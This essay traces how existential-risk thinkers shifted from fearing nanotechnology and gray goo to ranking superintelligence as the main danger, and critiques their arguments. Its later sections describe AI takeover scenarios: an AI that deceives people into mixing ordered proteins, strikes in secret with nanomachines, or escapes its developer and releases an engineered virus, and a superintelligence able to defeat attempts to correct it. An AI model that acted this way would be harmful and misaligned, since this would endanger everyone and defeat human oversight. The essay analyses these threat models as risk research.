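In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, written for a 1997 Foresight Institute conference, Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland argued that nanotechnology would make a confrontation between roughly equal powers unstable. He assumed that the basic machines might copy themselves in about 15 minutes. A country that started one generation late would then have about half its rival's forces, and one that started an hour, or four generations, late would be outnumbered 16 to 1. Gubrud thought that even a few-to-one advantage might be enough for a successful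 first strike, so each side would feel pressure to start early and then to attack before losing its lead.

Nuclear weapons have a steadying effect that molecular manufacturing might lack. A country with fewer warheads can still destroy its enemy's cities, so neither side gains much by rushing ahead. Gubrud worried that the new technology could weaken that deterrent by supplying cheap shelters, vast numbers of missile interceptors and insect-sized devices that sabotage warheads in their silos. A country that feared this might build many more nuclear weapons, perhaps millions. The oceans and space would be especially dangerous, because rival machines would mix there at close range and whoever fired first could strike everywhere at once.

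He gave little weight to more exotic threats, such as a self-copying germ that killed people with particular DNA. He wrote that such a germ was possible, but that it would endanger its makers, would probably be easy to defend against, and would be useless against an enemy with fully automated weapons.

Gubrud's timetable is probably too fast. He thought a build-up limited only by raw materials and energy could take as little as a day, but energy is a serious limit. At Freitas's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram, making a million tonnes of weapons, about the weight of ten large aircraft carriers, would take 10¹⁷ joules. That is roughly a third of the electricity the world now generates in a day. Gubrud also expected early systems to be slower and to need special facilities. If copying took a day, a country that started an hour late would lose little by the delay. But even if the build-up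 took months, countries would still have an incentive to get ahead, and their arms race could still lead to war.

*Nanotechnology and International Security* attributes the same danger to any military production system that advanced artificial intelligence has fully automated. For Gubrud, the danger came from factories being able to expand without waiting for human workers.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) made the minor importance of gray goo its main message. Its April 2003 report lists 11 risks, and KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003) quotes it on both an unstable arms race and a goo that could eat the biosphere. By December, CRN had issued a press release, *Gray Goo Is A Small Issue* (2003), which described runaway nanobots as more of a public issue than a scientific problem. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix summarised the dangers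 for Bostrom and Cirkovic's collection on global catastrophic risks. They named a fast arms race leading to global war, economic disruption and oppressive government, but did not mention goo by name.

Mike Treder, the other co-founder of CRN, added a reason why war might become more likely. In IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, he warns that molecular manufacturing could end countries' dependence on each other for trade. If each country could make what it needed from local materials, it would have less to lose by fighting its neighbours.

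Phoenix still held the core of this view in 2014. He expected attack to be much easier than defence, and mentioned mosquito-like machines that could deliver a poison. A country might therefore bomb a rival's laboratories to stop it getting the technology. But he had changed his mind about how to reduce the risk. He now thought gradual, public development by hobbyists and academics would be safer than a secret government project, because no country would gain a sudden lead. That makes sense if war is the main danger, but less so if it is a lone attacker, who would benefit from the same openness.

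The technical arguments against gray goo removed the worry about an accident, but not about a lone attacker or an arms race. Bostrom had ranked nanotechnology first because of deliberate misuse, so dropping the goo scenario can't by itself explain why nanotechnology later lost its place.

### Were they protecting the field's reputation?

Nanotechnologists had a motive to play down gray goo. According to Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* (2003), scientists feared that the public would reject nanotechnology as it had rejected genetically modified food in Britain and elsewhere. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of nanobots, had helped set off public alarm. In April 2003 Prince Charles raised concerns about nanotechnology, and ETC Group's *Nanotech Un-gooed!* recounts how "grey goo" reached the front pages and how scientists and industry attacked him for speaking up.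 ETC Group, a technology watchdog, was itself calling for a moratorium on nanotechnology research, according to Hughes's *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007).

Phoenix told GiveWell that leaders of the American government's National Nanotechnology Initiative and of an industry group, the NanoBusiness Alliance, had opposed molecular manufacturing because they worried that its perceived dangers would lead policymakers to cut nanotechnology funding in general. Reason's *The Smaller the Better* puts the initiative's funding at $774 million, most of it for research that had nothing to do with assemblers. Phoenix was not neutral, since he wanted more support for the field they opposed. Even if he was right, his account concerns people who were trying to distance themselves from Drexler, and is little evidence of Drexler's own motives.

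Drexler complained about the same pressure. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he writes that he described a worst case so that readers would weigh the risks along with the benefits, and did not expect swarms of nanobugs to dominate the public's idea of the technology. He says efforts to separate other research from goo then led to "false scientific denials" of his original ideas. He had good reason to want people to stop discussing goo, and the 2004 press release blamed such talk for hampering rational public debate.

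Drexler described a factory-like system in *Nanosystems* in 1992, more than ten years before the row over Prince Charles, which is evidence against the suspicion that he invented the factory design for public relations. Gubrud's 1997 warning about arms races also predated the row. The nanotechnologists' reasons for ranking gray goo lower were therefore available before they had a public relations problem.

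Their new emphasis also seems unlikely to have reassured anyone. CRN told the public to worry less about an accident and more about a world war, and said that international regulation might be needed. An organisation that cared only about its image would probably have said "inherently safe" and nothing more. Freitas, who worked for a nanotechnology company, asked for a moratorium on the most dangerous experiments.

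Reputation more likely affected the timing and the wording. Drexler and Phoenix published their paper about a year after the goo headlines, and its publicity presented an existing design as the end of a myth. The Foresight Institute said then that attention could move to "more important issues", including who would use the technology and how. Two years later, Jacobstein (2006) wrote in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that "neither amplifying nor downplaying" the risks would be critical to the field's positive development. Either a wish to protect the field or a wish to be accurate could explain that statement.

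## Bostrom's 2002 ranking and the case for building superintelligence first

Some of the people who played down gray goo also helped with Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, which ranked nanotechnology first. Freitas, Gubrud and Treder commented on the paper, and Bill Joy discussed it with Bostrom. Bostrom also thanked Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit with a similar plan to build superintelligence before anyone could misuse nanotechnology. After his talk to the Foresight Institute's Senior Associates, a group of its supporters, Bostrom wrote a note to the institute's readers, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*. In it, he said he had given particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology and wondered whether the text could become a white paper for the institute.

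In his published 2002 paper, Bostrom ranks nanotechnology above superintelligence as a cause of extinction. He also recommends developing superintelligence early, partly to protect against nanotechnology. The two positions are compatible, but someone who accepts the recommendation has a reason to work on AI first.

### The list

Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four groups. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch" humanity survives but never develops much further, in a "shriek" it reaches only a narrow and undesirable kind of advanced future, and in a "whimper" an advanced civilisation gradually loses what we value. His list of bangs begins:

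1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear war
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered pathogen
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology (gray goo)

Below these he ranked a catch-all for unforeseen dangers, then physics experiments, natural disease, asteroids and comets, and runaway global warming. This order was tentative, and the only other estimate he defended was for all existential risks together, which he thought it would be misguided to put below 25 percent. He gave no time frame in 2002, but when he repeated the figure in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he applied it to this century. He added that alarming estimates might partly reflect who chooses to write about the subject.

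Bostrom ranked nanotechnology first because he expected attack to be easier than defence. A destructive replicator seemed much simpler to develop than an "active shield", a worldwide system of defensive nanomachines, so there would probably be a period with weapons and no protection. Regulators would struggle during that period, for the reasons Joy gave. Even with a shield against terrorists, countries might enter the arms race Gubrud had described. Every work Bostrom cited in this entry was by Drexler, Merkle and his colleagues, Freitas or Gubrud. That doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but the ranking depended on their view that assemblers were feasible.

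Bostrom ranked nuclear war second, though he was unsure it would kill everyone. He did so partly because its effects on the climate were poorly understood and future arsenals could be larger. The world had about two thousand tons of plutonium, roughly ten times as much as its warheads contained. The third risk was that we live in a simulation and it gets shut down. This came from his own argument that advanced civilisations might simulate so many of their ancestors that almost all minds like ours would be simulated. He proposed no defence against a shutdown. He also didn't explain why he ranked engineered pathogens below superintelligence, despite the mousepox experiment.

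Superintelligence mattered more in the paper than its fourth place among the bangs suggests. Flawed superintelligence is also one of the shrieks, and so is a repressive world government, which a small group might create by controlling the first superintelligence. Bostrom lists nanotechnology only among the bangs. If he had added up all the ways each technology could cause an existential catastrophe, AI might already have come first in 2002, but there is no way to tell without probabilities.

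(He did not share Joy's fear of robots. He considered it extremely unlikely that robots of roughly human intelligence would exterminate humanity in a conventional war.)

### Changing the order instead of imposing a ban

Joy had wanted people to give up dangerous research, but Bostrom doubted that a ban could hold if a technology had large commercial potential. A ban that is sometimes broken is good enough for some dangers, and he gave the example of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single violation could be fatal if it released a weapon that copies itself in the wild.

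His alternative was differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protective ones arrive first. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying new biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it meant having defences in place before many independent powers could build offensive machines.

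Bostrom (2014) argued in *Superintelligence* that steering technology matters even if every important capability eventually arrives, because it makes a difference when each one arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. He compared research effort to sand pouring into a box, where the sand eventually fills the whole box but the person pouring decides where it piles up first. A common objection is that steering is futile because someone will develop any feasible technology anyway. Bostrom noticed that scientists raise this objection when a government proposes to cut their funding and almost never when it proposes to increase it.

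Bostrom's 2002 paper also described what governments might have to do if nanotechnology came first. He imagined that a leading laboratory had just built an assembler, plans for dangerous replicators were already on the internet, and rival laboratories were close behind. Countries would have to limit the use of assemblers and monitor one another thoroughly until a defence was ready. If a country refused to join and persuasion failed, he thought the others should be prepared to use force, even if that country had attacked nobody. A machine that could design the defence quickly looks very attractive by comparison.

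### Why superintelligence should come first

The order-of-arrival argument starts from the claim that humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) called this a gamble that we will probably have to take one day, because someone will likely build superintelligence if it is feasible. Developing nanotechnology first would only postpone the gamble.

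A lasting ban on superintelligence would make this premise false. Governments could try to enforce a ban by restricting chips and data centres. But it would have to hold in every country for as long as people could still build superintelligence, and better methods could let them build it with less equipment. Over a long enough period, the premise still seems more likely to be true than not.

A superintelligence would reduce the danger from nanotechnology. It could advise on policy, and it could shorten the time between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defence by speeding up research. If human researchers would finish the defence ten years after the weapon, a superintelligence doing the same research a hundred times faster would cut the gap to about five weeks.

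Building superintelligence first could also speed up the development of nanotechnological weapons, because Bostrom included mature molecular manufacturing among the technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop quickly. The plan works only if whoever controls the superintelligence, or the superintelligence itself, uses the lead to prepare a defence before others have such weapons.

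The final premise is that nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. An assembler wouldn't help anyone decide which goals to give a machine. Nanotechnology could even make the problem harder by providing very powerful computers. In his later book, Bostrom argued that faster hardware would leave less time for safety research and might encourage programmers to create AI by brute-force methods they understood poorly.

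If all this is right, humanity faces the full risk from only one technology when superintelligence comes first, but from both when nanotechnology does. In 2003 Bostrom concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk seemed to be to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". This conclusion also depends on nanotechnology being close enough that it could arrive first. If it were a century further away than superintelligence, there would be no need to hurry.

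### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose superintelligence and nanotechnology each carry a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe, but a superintelligence that turned out well would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 2 percent. The chance of surviving both is the product of the chances of surviving each one.

| Order | Survive AI | Survive nanotechnology | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
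| Nanotechnology first | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| AI first | 90% | 98% | 88% |
| AI first, but in haste | 80% | 98% | 78% |

Building AI first lowers the total risk by about seven percentage points if the AI is equally risky in either order. It becomes the worse choice if hurrying raises the AI risk above about 17 percent, as doubling it to 20 percent would.

If the AI risk is the same in both orders, its size doesn't affect which order is better. With an AI risk of 60 percent, the chance of survival is about 39 percent with AI first and 36 percent with nanotechnology first. Bostrom could therefore write in 2014 that there might be a case for hastening superintelligence even if it were the riskiest technology. But a high AI risk leaves much less room for error, because the advantage would disappear if building AI first raised that risk from 60 to just over 63 percent.

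The case for hurrying also depends on a large risk from nanotechnology. If that risk were 3 percent instead of 10, hurrying would do more harm than good if it raised the AI risk from 10 percent to more than about 11 percent. Someone who stopped worrying about assemblers would therefore lose most of their reason to rush, but would still face the original 10 percent risk from AI.

### The cost of lost preparation time

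Haste could easily raise the risk by more than that. Before anyone switches on a superintelligence, researchers have to work out how to make sure it does what its makers intend, which Bostrom called the control problem. Careful work takes time, so building it "with great care" can conflict with building it "as soon as possible." Bostrom doesn't say in the 2003 paper how to trade one against the other.

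*Superintelligence* addresses this objection. Bostrom wrote that arguments for an early arrival depend on the assumption that creating superintelligence is equally risky whenever it happens, and he gave strong reasons to doubt this. Researchers had only recently recognised the control problem and had found most of their best ideas about it in roughly the previous decade, so a few more decades could bring much more progress. Countries might also learn to cooperate better in the meantime, though he said the weight of this point depends on how optimistic one is about such trends.

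Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk to work out how much harm a delay would do. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation. A step risk comes from making a transition, and going faster may not reduce it. In his example, someone who runs through a minefield at twice the speed does not halve the danger. He thought superintelligence might be a step risk, at least if the final stage of its development was fast.

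Bostrom judged the existing state risk to be low, meaning that an existential catastrophe within a decade seemed very unlikely to him if technology stayed as it was. Delaying superintelligence could therefore reduce the total risk. If waiting ten years added a 0.5 percent chance of some other catastrophe, but the extra research lowered the AI risk from 10 to 8 percent, the overall chance of survival would rise from 90 to about 91.5 percent.

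In *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on the book, Kenzi Amodei disputed the low estimate. She appealed to the Great Filter, the idea that we see no alien civilisations because at least one step towards becoming visible is very improbable. If that step is still ahead of us, something usually stops civilisations at about our stage. AI is a poor candidate for that something, because a superintelligence that destroyed its makers might spread through space and become visible. Other dangers would then deserve more weight, and waiting would be less safe. But the improbable step may be in the past, perhaps at the origin of life, and in 2002 Bostrom had concluded that such arguments couldn't yet tell us much.

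By 2014 Bostrom no longer called for building superintelligence as soon as possible, but he still saw an initial case for developing it before nanotechnology. He noted that the order in which the two arrive may matter more than the date. Someone who wants superintelligence to arrive late, but still before nanotechnology, has to delay nanotechnology even more.

He also allowed that the preferred order might be wrong. Nanotechnology could act as a "footstool", an easier challenge that pushes countries to cooperate and build better institutions before they face superintelligence. In the illustration, the two orders would tie at 88 percent if experience with nanotechnology cut the AI risk from 10 to 2 percent. That is a lot to expect from experience with a different technology, because treaties and inspections might carry over, but countries would still lack a method for giving a machine safe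 goals.

Drexler separately argued for starting early on nanotechnology, on the grounds that society would prepare seriously only once a large research programme was under way. A programme that starts early has further to go before it succeeds, which leaves more years for preparation. Bostrom reconstructed this argument from *Engines of Creation* and checked it with Drexler. He didn't endorse this kind of reasoning, which relies on other people failing to respond to an honest warning. If the strategy worked, it could also bring forward nanotechnology, which Bostrom wanted to arrive after superintelligence.

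All of this counts future people equally with those alive now. On the person-affecting view, Bostrom thought the benefit of faster progress probably outweighed the extra existential risk, because a successful superintelligence might prevent people who are alive today from dying of old age.

### The uploading exception

In 2002 Bostrom's main exception to his preferred order was that nanotechnology might have to come first if it is important to reach superintelligence by improving uploads (human minds transferred from brains to computers) rather than by programming an AI. Nanotechnology would make uploading much easier. Uploads are attractive because a successful one would keep a person's values, so nobody would have to write its goals from scratch.

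But an upload with human values isn't necessarily safe. The same paper ranks a takeover by a self-improving upload first among the shrieks, just above flawed superintelligence. In that scenario, one upload becomes far more intelligent than everyone else and shapes the future to suit itself.

Bostrom examined this route at length in 2014 under the name "whole brain emulation". Emulations might greatly help with the control problem. If a careful team had a six-month lead and its emulations ran 100,000 times faster than a human brain, the emulations would have the equivalent of 50,000 years to work on it.

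But research on emulation might produce an AI that copies some features of the brain but lacks human motives, which he considered especially unsafe. Even if emulation succeeded, someone could still build an AI later, so humanity would have to get through two risky transitions. He thought emulation would probably make the second transition safer, but found it very unclear whether it would lower the total risk. The exception is therefore a weak reason to want nanotechnology first, unless one is quite pessimistic about humans solving the control problem on their own.

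### How the remedy became the main danger

A person could agree with the 2002 ranking and still conclude that AI deserves most of the attention. In the illustration, both technologies start with a 10 percent risk. If nanotechnology comes first, it contributes 10 percentage points and AI contributes 9, because AI can destroy only a world that has survived nanotechnology. If AI comes first, it contributes 10 points and nanotechnology only 1.8. AI's share of the total risk rises from just under half to about 85 percent, even though the initial estimate for each technology is the same.

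The result is the same even if nanotechnology starts out as the greater danger. Suppose its risk without help from a superintelligence is 20 percent, twice the AI risk. If a superintelligence would still cut that to 2 percent, AI accounts for about 85 percent of the danger on the AI-first path.

In 2003 Bostrom wrote that it was hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help solve. He also thought the first one might be so powerful that nobody could stop it from pursuing its main goal. The power it would need to protect the world from every rival weapon would also let it defeat any attempt to correct it. If its makers mistakenly gave it the goal of manufacturing paperclips, it could turn the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories.

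The argument moves AI to the top without any new evidence about machines, pathogens or assemblers, but only for people who think superintelligence is feasible and could arrive in time to help. Anyone who expected it to take centuries would still have to face nanotechnology and engineered pathogens without it. The argument did not immediately settle the matter for Bostrom either. Seven years after his ranking, he named designer viruses, nanotechnological weapons and superintelligent machines in *The Future of Humanity* without putting any of them first.

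## The Singularity Institute's change of plan, from beating nanotechnology to making AI safe

Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology, and Eliezer Yudkowsky set out to build it. In July 2000, at age 20, he helped found the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) for that purpose. Within about three years he had given up on beating nanotechnology and decided that nobody should build a superintelligence before knowing how to make it safe. Many of his posts from those years are still online, so readers can check later accounts, including his own, against them.

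### Beating the nanotechnologists

Yudkowsky already wanted to build AI when he began to fear nanotechnology. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he describes growing up believing that people who warned about new technology were nearly always wrong. In 1997 or 1998 he joined a debate about whether nanotechnological weapons would be easier to make than to defend against. Some people expected walls of diamond-like material to protect them, and he pointed out that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon. During the argument he noticed for the first time that all intelligent life from Earth might die out. He concluded that AI had to come before nanotechnology, so he kept his existing plan, "but now, with a different reason".

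He explained that reason to the Extropians, a mailing list that Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) calls the birthplace of today's transhumanist futurism. In late 1998 he wrote that he was in a hurry primarily "to beat the nanotechnologists". He argued that if nuclear war didn't destroy humanity in 2000, gray goo would a few years later, and that slowing the research would only hand it to Saddam Hussein. Billy Brown, who quoted this in his reply, had never found gray goo plausible. He expected even a fairly specialised assembler to have more components than a space shuttle, so he thought progress would come in small steps and no group would get far ahead.

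Yudkowsky did not find the prospect of gradual progress in nanotechnology reassuring. In January, Yudkowsky (1999) argued that a group that suddenly acquired perfect nanotechnology could take over the world without much of a fight, but that primitive nanotechnology would lead to "destabilizing competition" and wars with half-finished weapons. He still expected a slow start when he founded the institute. In a post of 12 July 2000, he guessed that the first materials might cost up to millions of dollars a gram, with prices falling tenfold every year or so. At that rate, the price would take about nine years to fall from a million dollars a gram to a dollar a kilogram, which is long enough for an arms race.

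In March 1999 he put humanity's chance of survival at 30 percent or less, according to a reply by another list member, den Otter. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for superintelligence, but he expected a nanotechnological war before 2015. On his most optimistic schedule AI would arrive in 2006, but the war could come as early as 2003. By these dates, the war would probably come first unless someone sped up AI development.

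Later retellings have simplified this history. The satirical forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* turns Yudkowsky's estimate into a forecast of a more than 70 percent chance that nanotechnology would cause human extinction, and describes him as already rushing to build "friendly" AI. His actual figure was for humanity's survival in general, and he hadn't yet started to work on making AI friendly. In the message containing his estimate, he wrote that the danger was why he wasn't "being picky about what kind of Singularity I'll accept".

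Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence greater than human. He proposed to reach it with a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesign itself. He called nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. His estimated arrival dates were about 2010 for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading. Each estimate assumed the then-current rate of progress and that none of the other technologies came first.

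He thought a determined effort could bring AI forward to between 2005 and 2010, because it was easy to invest in. He thought uploading could not catch up. In a January 2000 post, he wrote that uploading required advanced nanotechnology, which would come after the weapons, whereas AI could run on a supercomputer IBM was already planning.

The *Plan* acknowledges how little evidence there was for the deadline. Yudkowsky found Gubrud's paper on arms races convincing, but he admitted that he had trouble picturing how the world would descend into war and could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through. For nanotechnology's arrival, he started with Drexler's prediction of 2015 and moved it earlier after reports of breakthroughs and new investment. He did not say where most of his other dates came from.

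He also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would come first. In that case, he wanted survival stations in space and a ready-made design for a "brute-force" AI, which would make up for its lack of intelligence by running on the enormous computers that nanotechnology would provide. He considered that design the most effective preparation. A few years later, he thought an AI that became powerful through computing power alone, without anyone fully understanding it, would be close to the worst outcome.

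Some of Yudkowsky's readers already thought the AI plan was dangerous. In July 1999 one of them, den Otter, called it "reckless to the point of being suicidal", because a superintelligence might have better uses for our atoms. Yudkowsky answered that he had used almost exactly those words about trying to stop or slow the Singularity.

### Friendly AI as a fallback

Yudkowsky could accept any kind of superintelligence because he thought a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. According to his later essay *That Tiny Note of Discord*, his doubts began in 2000, when he considered the possibility that life had no meaning. In that case there would be nothing right for the machine to discover, but people might still prefer that it didn't kill them, and Brian Atkins, the institute's first funder, presumably would. Yudkowsky felt he owed Atkins a fallback for that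 case, so he began to work out how to put a morality into a machine.

The result was *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length design for a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI. Much of it is about how an AI's psychology might differ from a human's. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its goals as a best guess at what its programmers had meant, so that it would take corrections as useful information and have no reason to resist them.

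This work did not mean that he now considered AI the greater danger. In January 2001 John Marlow, another member of the Extropians list, told him that nanotechnology was by far the biggest risk but offered nearly limitless benefits, while an AI brighter than humans offered "only certain disaster". Yudkowsky's answer of 13 January was that AI was "much less risky than nanotechnology". He thought he knew how to build a Friendly AI, and he couldn't see any way of developing nanotechnology that didn't end in a short war. He gave the probability of human survival as a product:

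P(survival) = P(AI comes first) × P(Friendly AI is possible) × P(the first group to build AI makes it Friendly)

With invented values of 50, 80 and 50 percent, humanity has a 20 percent chance. If haste raises the first value to 75 percent but cuts the last to 30 percent, the chance falls to 18 percent. Yudkowsky was confident about the last value, so he saw little risk in haste. The formula also gives humanity no chance if nanotechnology comes first, which is a much stronger claim than the argument about arms races supports.

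The institute was still planning to build the AI itself. Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* relays an announcement from Yudkowsky, a Foresight Senior Associate, that the organisation was starting to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other projects and aimed in the long term to bring about the Singularity directly. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he criticises himself harshly over this period. He had admitted that AI could be dangerous and had dropped an earlier idea for an open-source crash programme, but the institute still meant to start coding as soon as it had enough money.

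### When he changed his mind

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates the break to late 2002, when he looked back at his AI proposals of 1997 and saw what they could have done. He realised he had to stop and say he didn't yet know how to build a safe AI. An index page for the same series, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, puts the final change in 2003, and he has admitted that he is unsure of the order of events and even of the years. There is firmer evidence that he had changed his mind by December 2004, when he wrote in a message that his old belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences was a mistake.

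In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the turning point as the moment he understood the general idea of an optimisation process, which steers the world towards particular outcomes. Evolution is an example. It has produced parasites as well as eyes and wings, because morality plays no part in it. If intelligence is a much more powerful process of this kind, being good at reaching a goal doesn't guarantee that people would like the goal.

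AI moved ahead of nanotechnology because Yudkowsky raised his estimate of the danger from AI. Nothing in these accounts suggests that he had come to see nanotechnology as safer. He reached the higher estimate by thinking about minds and evolution, without any new experiment or any AI system that had behaved badly. So the change can't have come from the technical case against gray goo that Drexler and Phoenix published in 2004, and it is only as sound as the philosophical argument behind it.

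Yudkowsky's main argument in 2000 had been that time was running out. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made a similar case for haste in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. Legg thought that making an AI Friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so a team that insisted on safety first would probably lose to one that didn't. Yudkowsky replied that safety wasn't a separate part that a team could add or leave out, and that people couldn't see what the problem required until they turned their backs on their "rivals and the ticking clock".

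Yudkowsky worked on AI throughout, first because he expected it to be good, then to beat nanotechnology, and finally because it was dangerous. He criticises his younger self for repeatedly finding new arguments for an old plan. But the last change made him put off the project he had founded the institute to carry out. He still thought the institute should solve the problem itself. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he says that civilisation wasn't handling the problem on its own, "so our mission: just go do it". By then this meant mapping out theoretical problems and holding research workshops.

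### Does the risk from AI contain the others?

Yudkowsky presented his new position to a wider audience in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's collection. A draft of the chapter (Yudkowsky, 2006) is dated 31 August, about two years before the book came out. The chapter begins with a warning that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it", as Yudkowsky himself arguably had in January 2001.

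Like Bostrom, he still argued that safe AI should come before nanotechnology, because AI would help with nanotechnology but not the reverse. He had made the same argument in his January 2001 post, where he wrote that it didn't matter which of the two was the greater risk. But he no longer claimed that AI was the lesser risk.

The chapter also supports a different reason for putting AI first. People invented vaccines, bombs and computers by using their intelligence, so a system much better at science could presumably develop whatever people could, and probably sooner. If it were hostile, it could use an engineered pathogen, molecular manufacturing or some weapon that nobody has thought of. On this view, the risk from AI includes the other two, and listing all three as separate risks obscures that.

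This is a good argument about what a superintelligence could do, but it doesn't show that AI is the most probable cause of extinction. Suppose there is an 8 percent chance this century that people will wipe themselves out with an engineered pathogen. Suppose also that there is a 30 percent chance of a superintelligence, and a one in five chance that it would be hostile and succeed in killing everyone. The risk from AI is then 6 percent. Pathogens would still be the larger risk, even though the AI could make any pathogen that a person could, because a terrorist could release a virus before anyone has built a superintelligence.

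The argument also doesn't show which technology will arrive first. In 2000, Yudkowsky already believed that a superintelligence would have almost unlimited technical ability, but he feared nanotechnology more because he expected it ten years sooner.

It also gives no reason to think that the AI would be hostile. Yudkowsky argued separately that almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy. An AI could therefore kill people without hating them, because they are "made out of atoms" that it could use for something else. Someone who rejects this argument, or who thinks researchers will learn to give machines safe goals, can accept that the danger from AI includes the other dangers and still rank it below them.

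The claim that the reverse doesn't hold also conflicts with Yudkowsky's statement, in the same January 2001 post, that anyone with a computer built by nanotechnology could create AI by brute force. If he was right, a world that gets assemblers first will probably get a poorly understood superintelligence soon afterwards, so the risk from nanotechnology also includes the risk from AI. The one-way argument then holds only for engineered pathogens.

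It is more convincing as advice about where to work. A vaccine protects against one disease, and an active shield might stop replicators, but a hostile superintelligence can look for a way around any single defence. The only protection that covers every route is to make sure that the AI isn't hostile or that nobody builds it. The advice is less clear for weaker systems. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at each level of AI ability. If a system can help a person design a pathogen but can't do much on its own, vaccines and disease monitoring still protect against it.

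### Nanotechnology as the AI's tool

Yudkowsky stopped treating nanotechnology as the main danger, but he kept it as the way an AI might defeat humanity. In the 2008 chapter, an AI that exists only as software learns to predict how proteins fold, which lets it design proteins to do a particular job. It orders them from commercial laboratories by email and gets someone to mix them, through payment or deception. The proteins form a crude machine that can follow instructions. That machine builds a better one, and so on until the AI has full molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thought the process might take about a week.

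The AI in this scenario needs nanotechnology to replace human industry as well as to kill people. If it wiped out humanity with a plague, it would lose the people who run its power stations and make its chips. Assemblers, machines that can build more machines from ordinary materials, would let it do without those people before anyone had time to react. In 2002 Bostrom had instead worried about a person misusing an assembler.

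Bostrom told a similar story in *Superintelligence* in 2014. His AI prepares in secret and then strikes everywhere at once, perhaps with tiny factories that produce nerve gas or mosquito-like robots. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, imagined "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines with a diamond-like structure that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. They spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same moment. They closely resemble Freitas's gray dust, which also used sunlight and air, but an AI designs them and decides when they strike.

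An engineered pathogen has since taken over part of nanotechnology's role in these scenarios. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, includes a long fictional scenario about an AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that made it and releases an engineered virus that causes cancer. The survivors need AI to find treatments and robots to replace lost workers, so they build the industry that Sable later uses without them. Advanced molecular machinery comes later, when Sable is more intelligent and already has most of what it needs. This scenario is slower than the 2008 one, but its first weapon is much closer to existing biology.

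### The objection from chemistry

The diamondoid bacteria drew the most detailed criticism, in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, a 2023 investigation on the Effective Altruism Forum by the computational physicist who writes as titotal. Yudkowsky had coined the phrase. The closest idea in the scientific literature was a proposal to build diamond structures one atom at a time with a very fine probe. Freitas, Merkle and a few others had simulated some of the steps on computers, but experimenters had done little more than move individual atoms on other materials. No one had built a working part out of diamond, let alone a machine that could copy itself. titotal considered the field close to a dead end and thought diamondoid bacteria were a poor leading example of the danger from AI.

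That is strong evidence that people won't make such machines soon, but weaker evidence that a superintelligence couldn't, since it might succeed where a small and poorly funded field had failed. Yudkowsky recalled that critics had once doubted whether even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, yet in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them.

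But the precedent covers only the first step of his 2008 scenario. Predicting the shape of one protein is much easier than designing a set of proteins that will assemble themselves into a programmable factory. An AI would also have to find a chemical route from proteins to diamond. Proteins work in water, and no known organism makes diamond, while the experiments that move single atoms usually need a vacuum and often extreme cold.

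The AI would probably need experiments to find that route, and thinking faster wouldn't speed up the chemical reactions. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that some laboratories promised to deliver within 72 hours. If the AI got everything right on the first attempt, a week might be enough. If it needed 50 consecutive rounds of trial and error, the deliveries alone would take five months, and people would have many more chances to notice.

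The usual reply is that the argument doesn't depend on any particular weapon. Yudkowsky presented the diamondoid bacteria as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so refuting them would remove one example without disproving the conclusion. He and Soares compare the situation to a beginner's game against a strong chess program, where the beginner can predict that the program will win but not which moves it will make. They also point out that living things already show that tiny self-copying machines are possible, and describe a tree as a factory that builds itself mostly out of air, water and sunlight.

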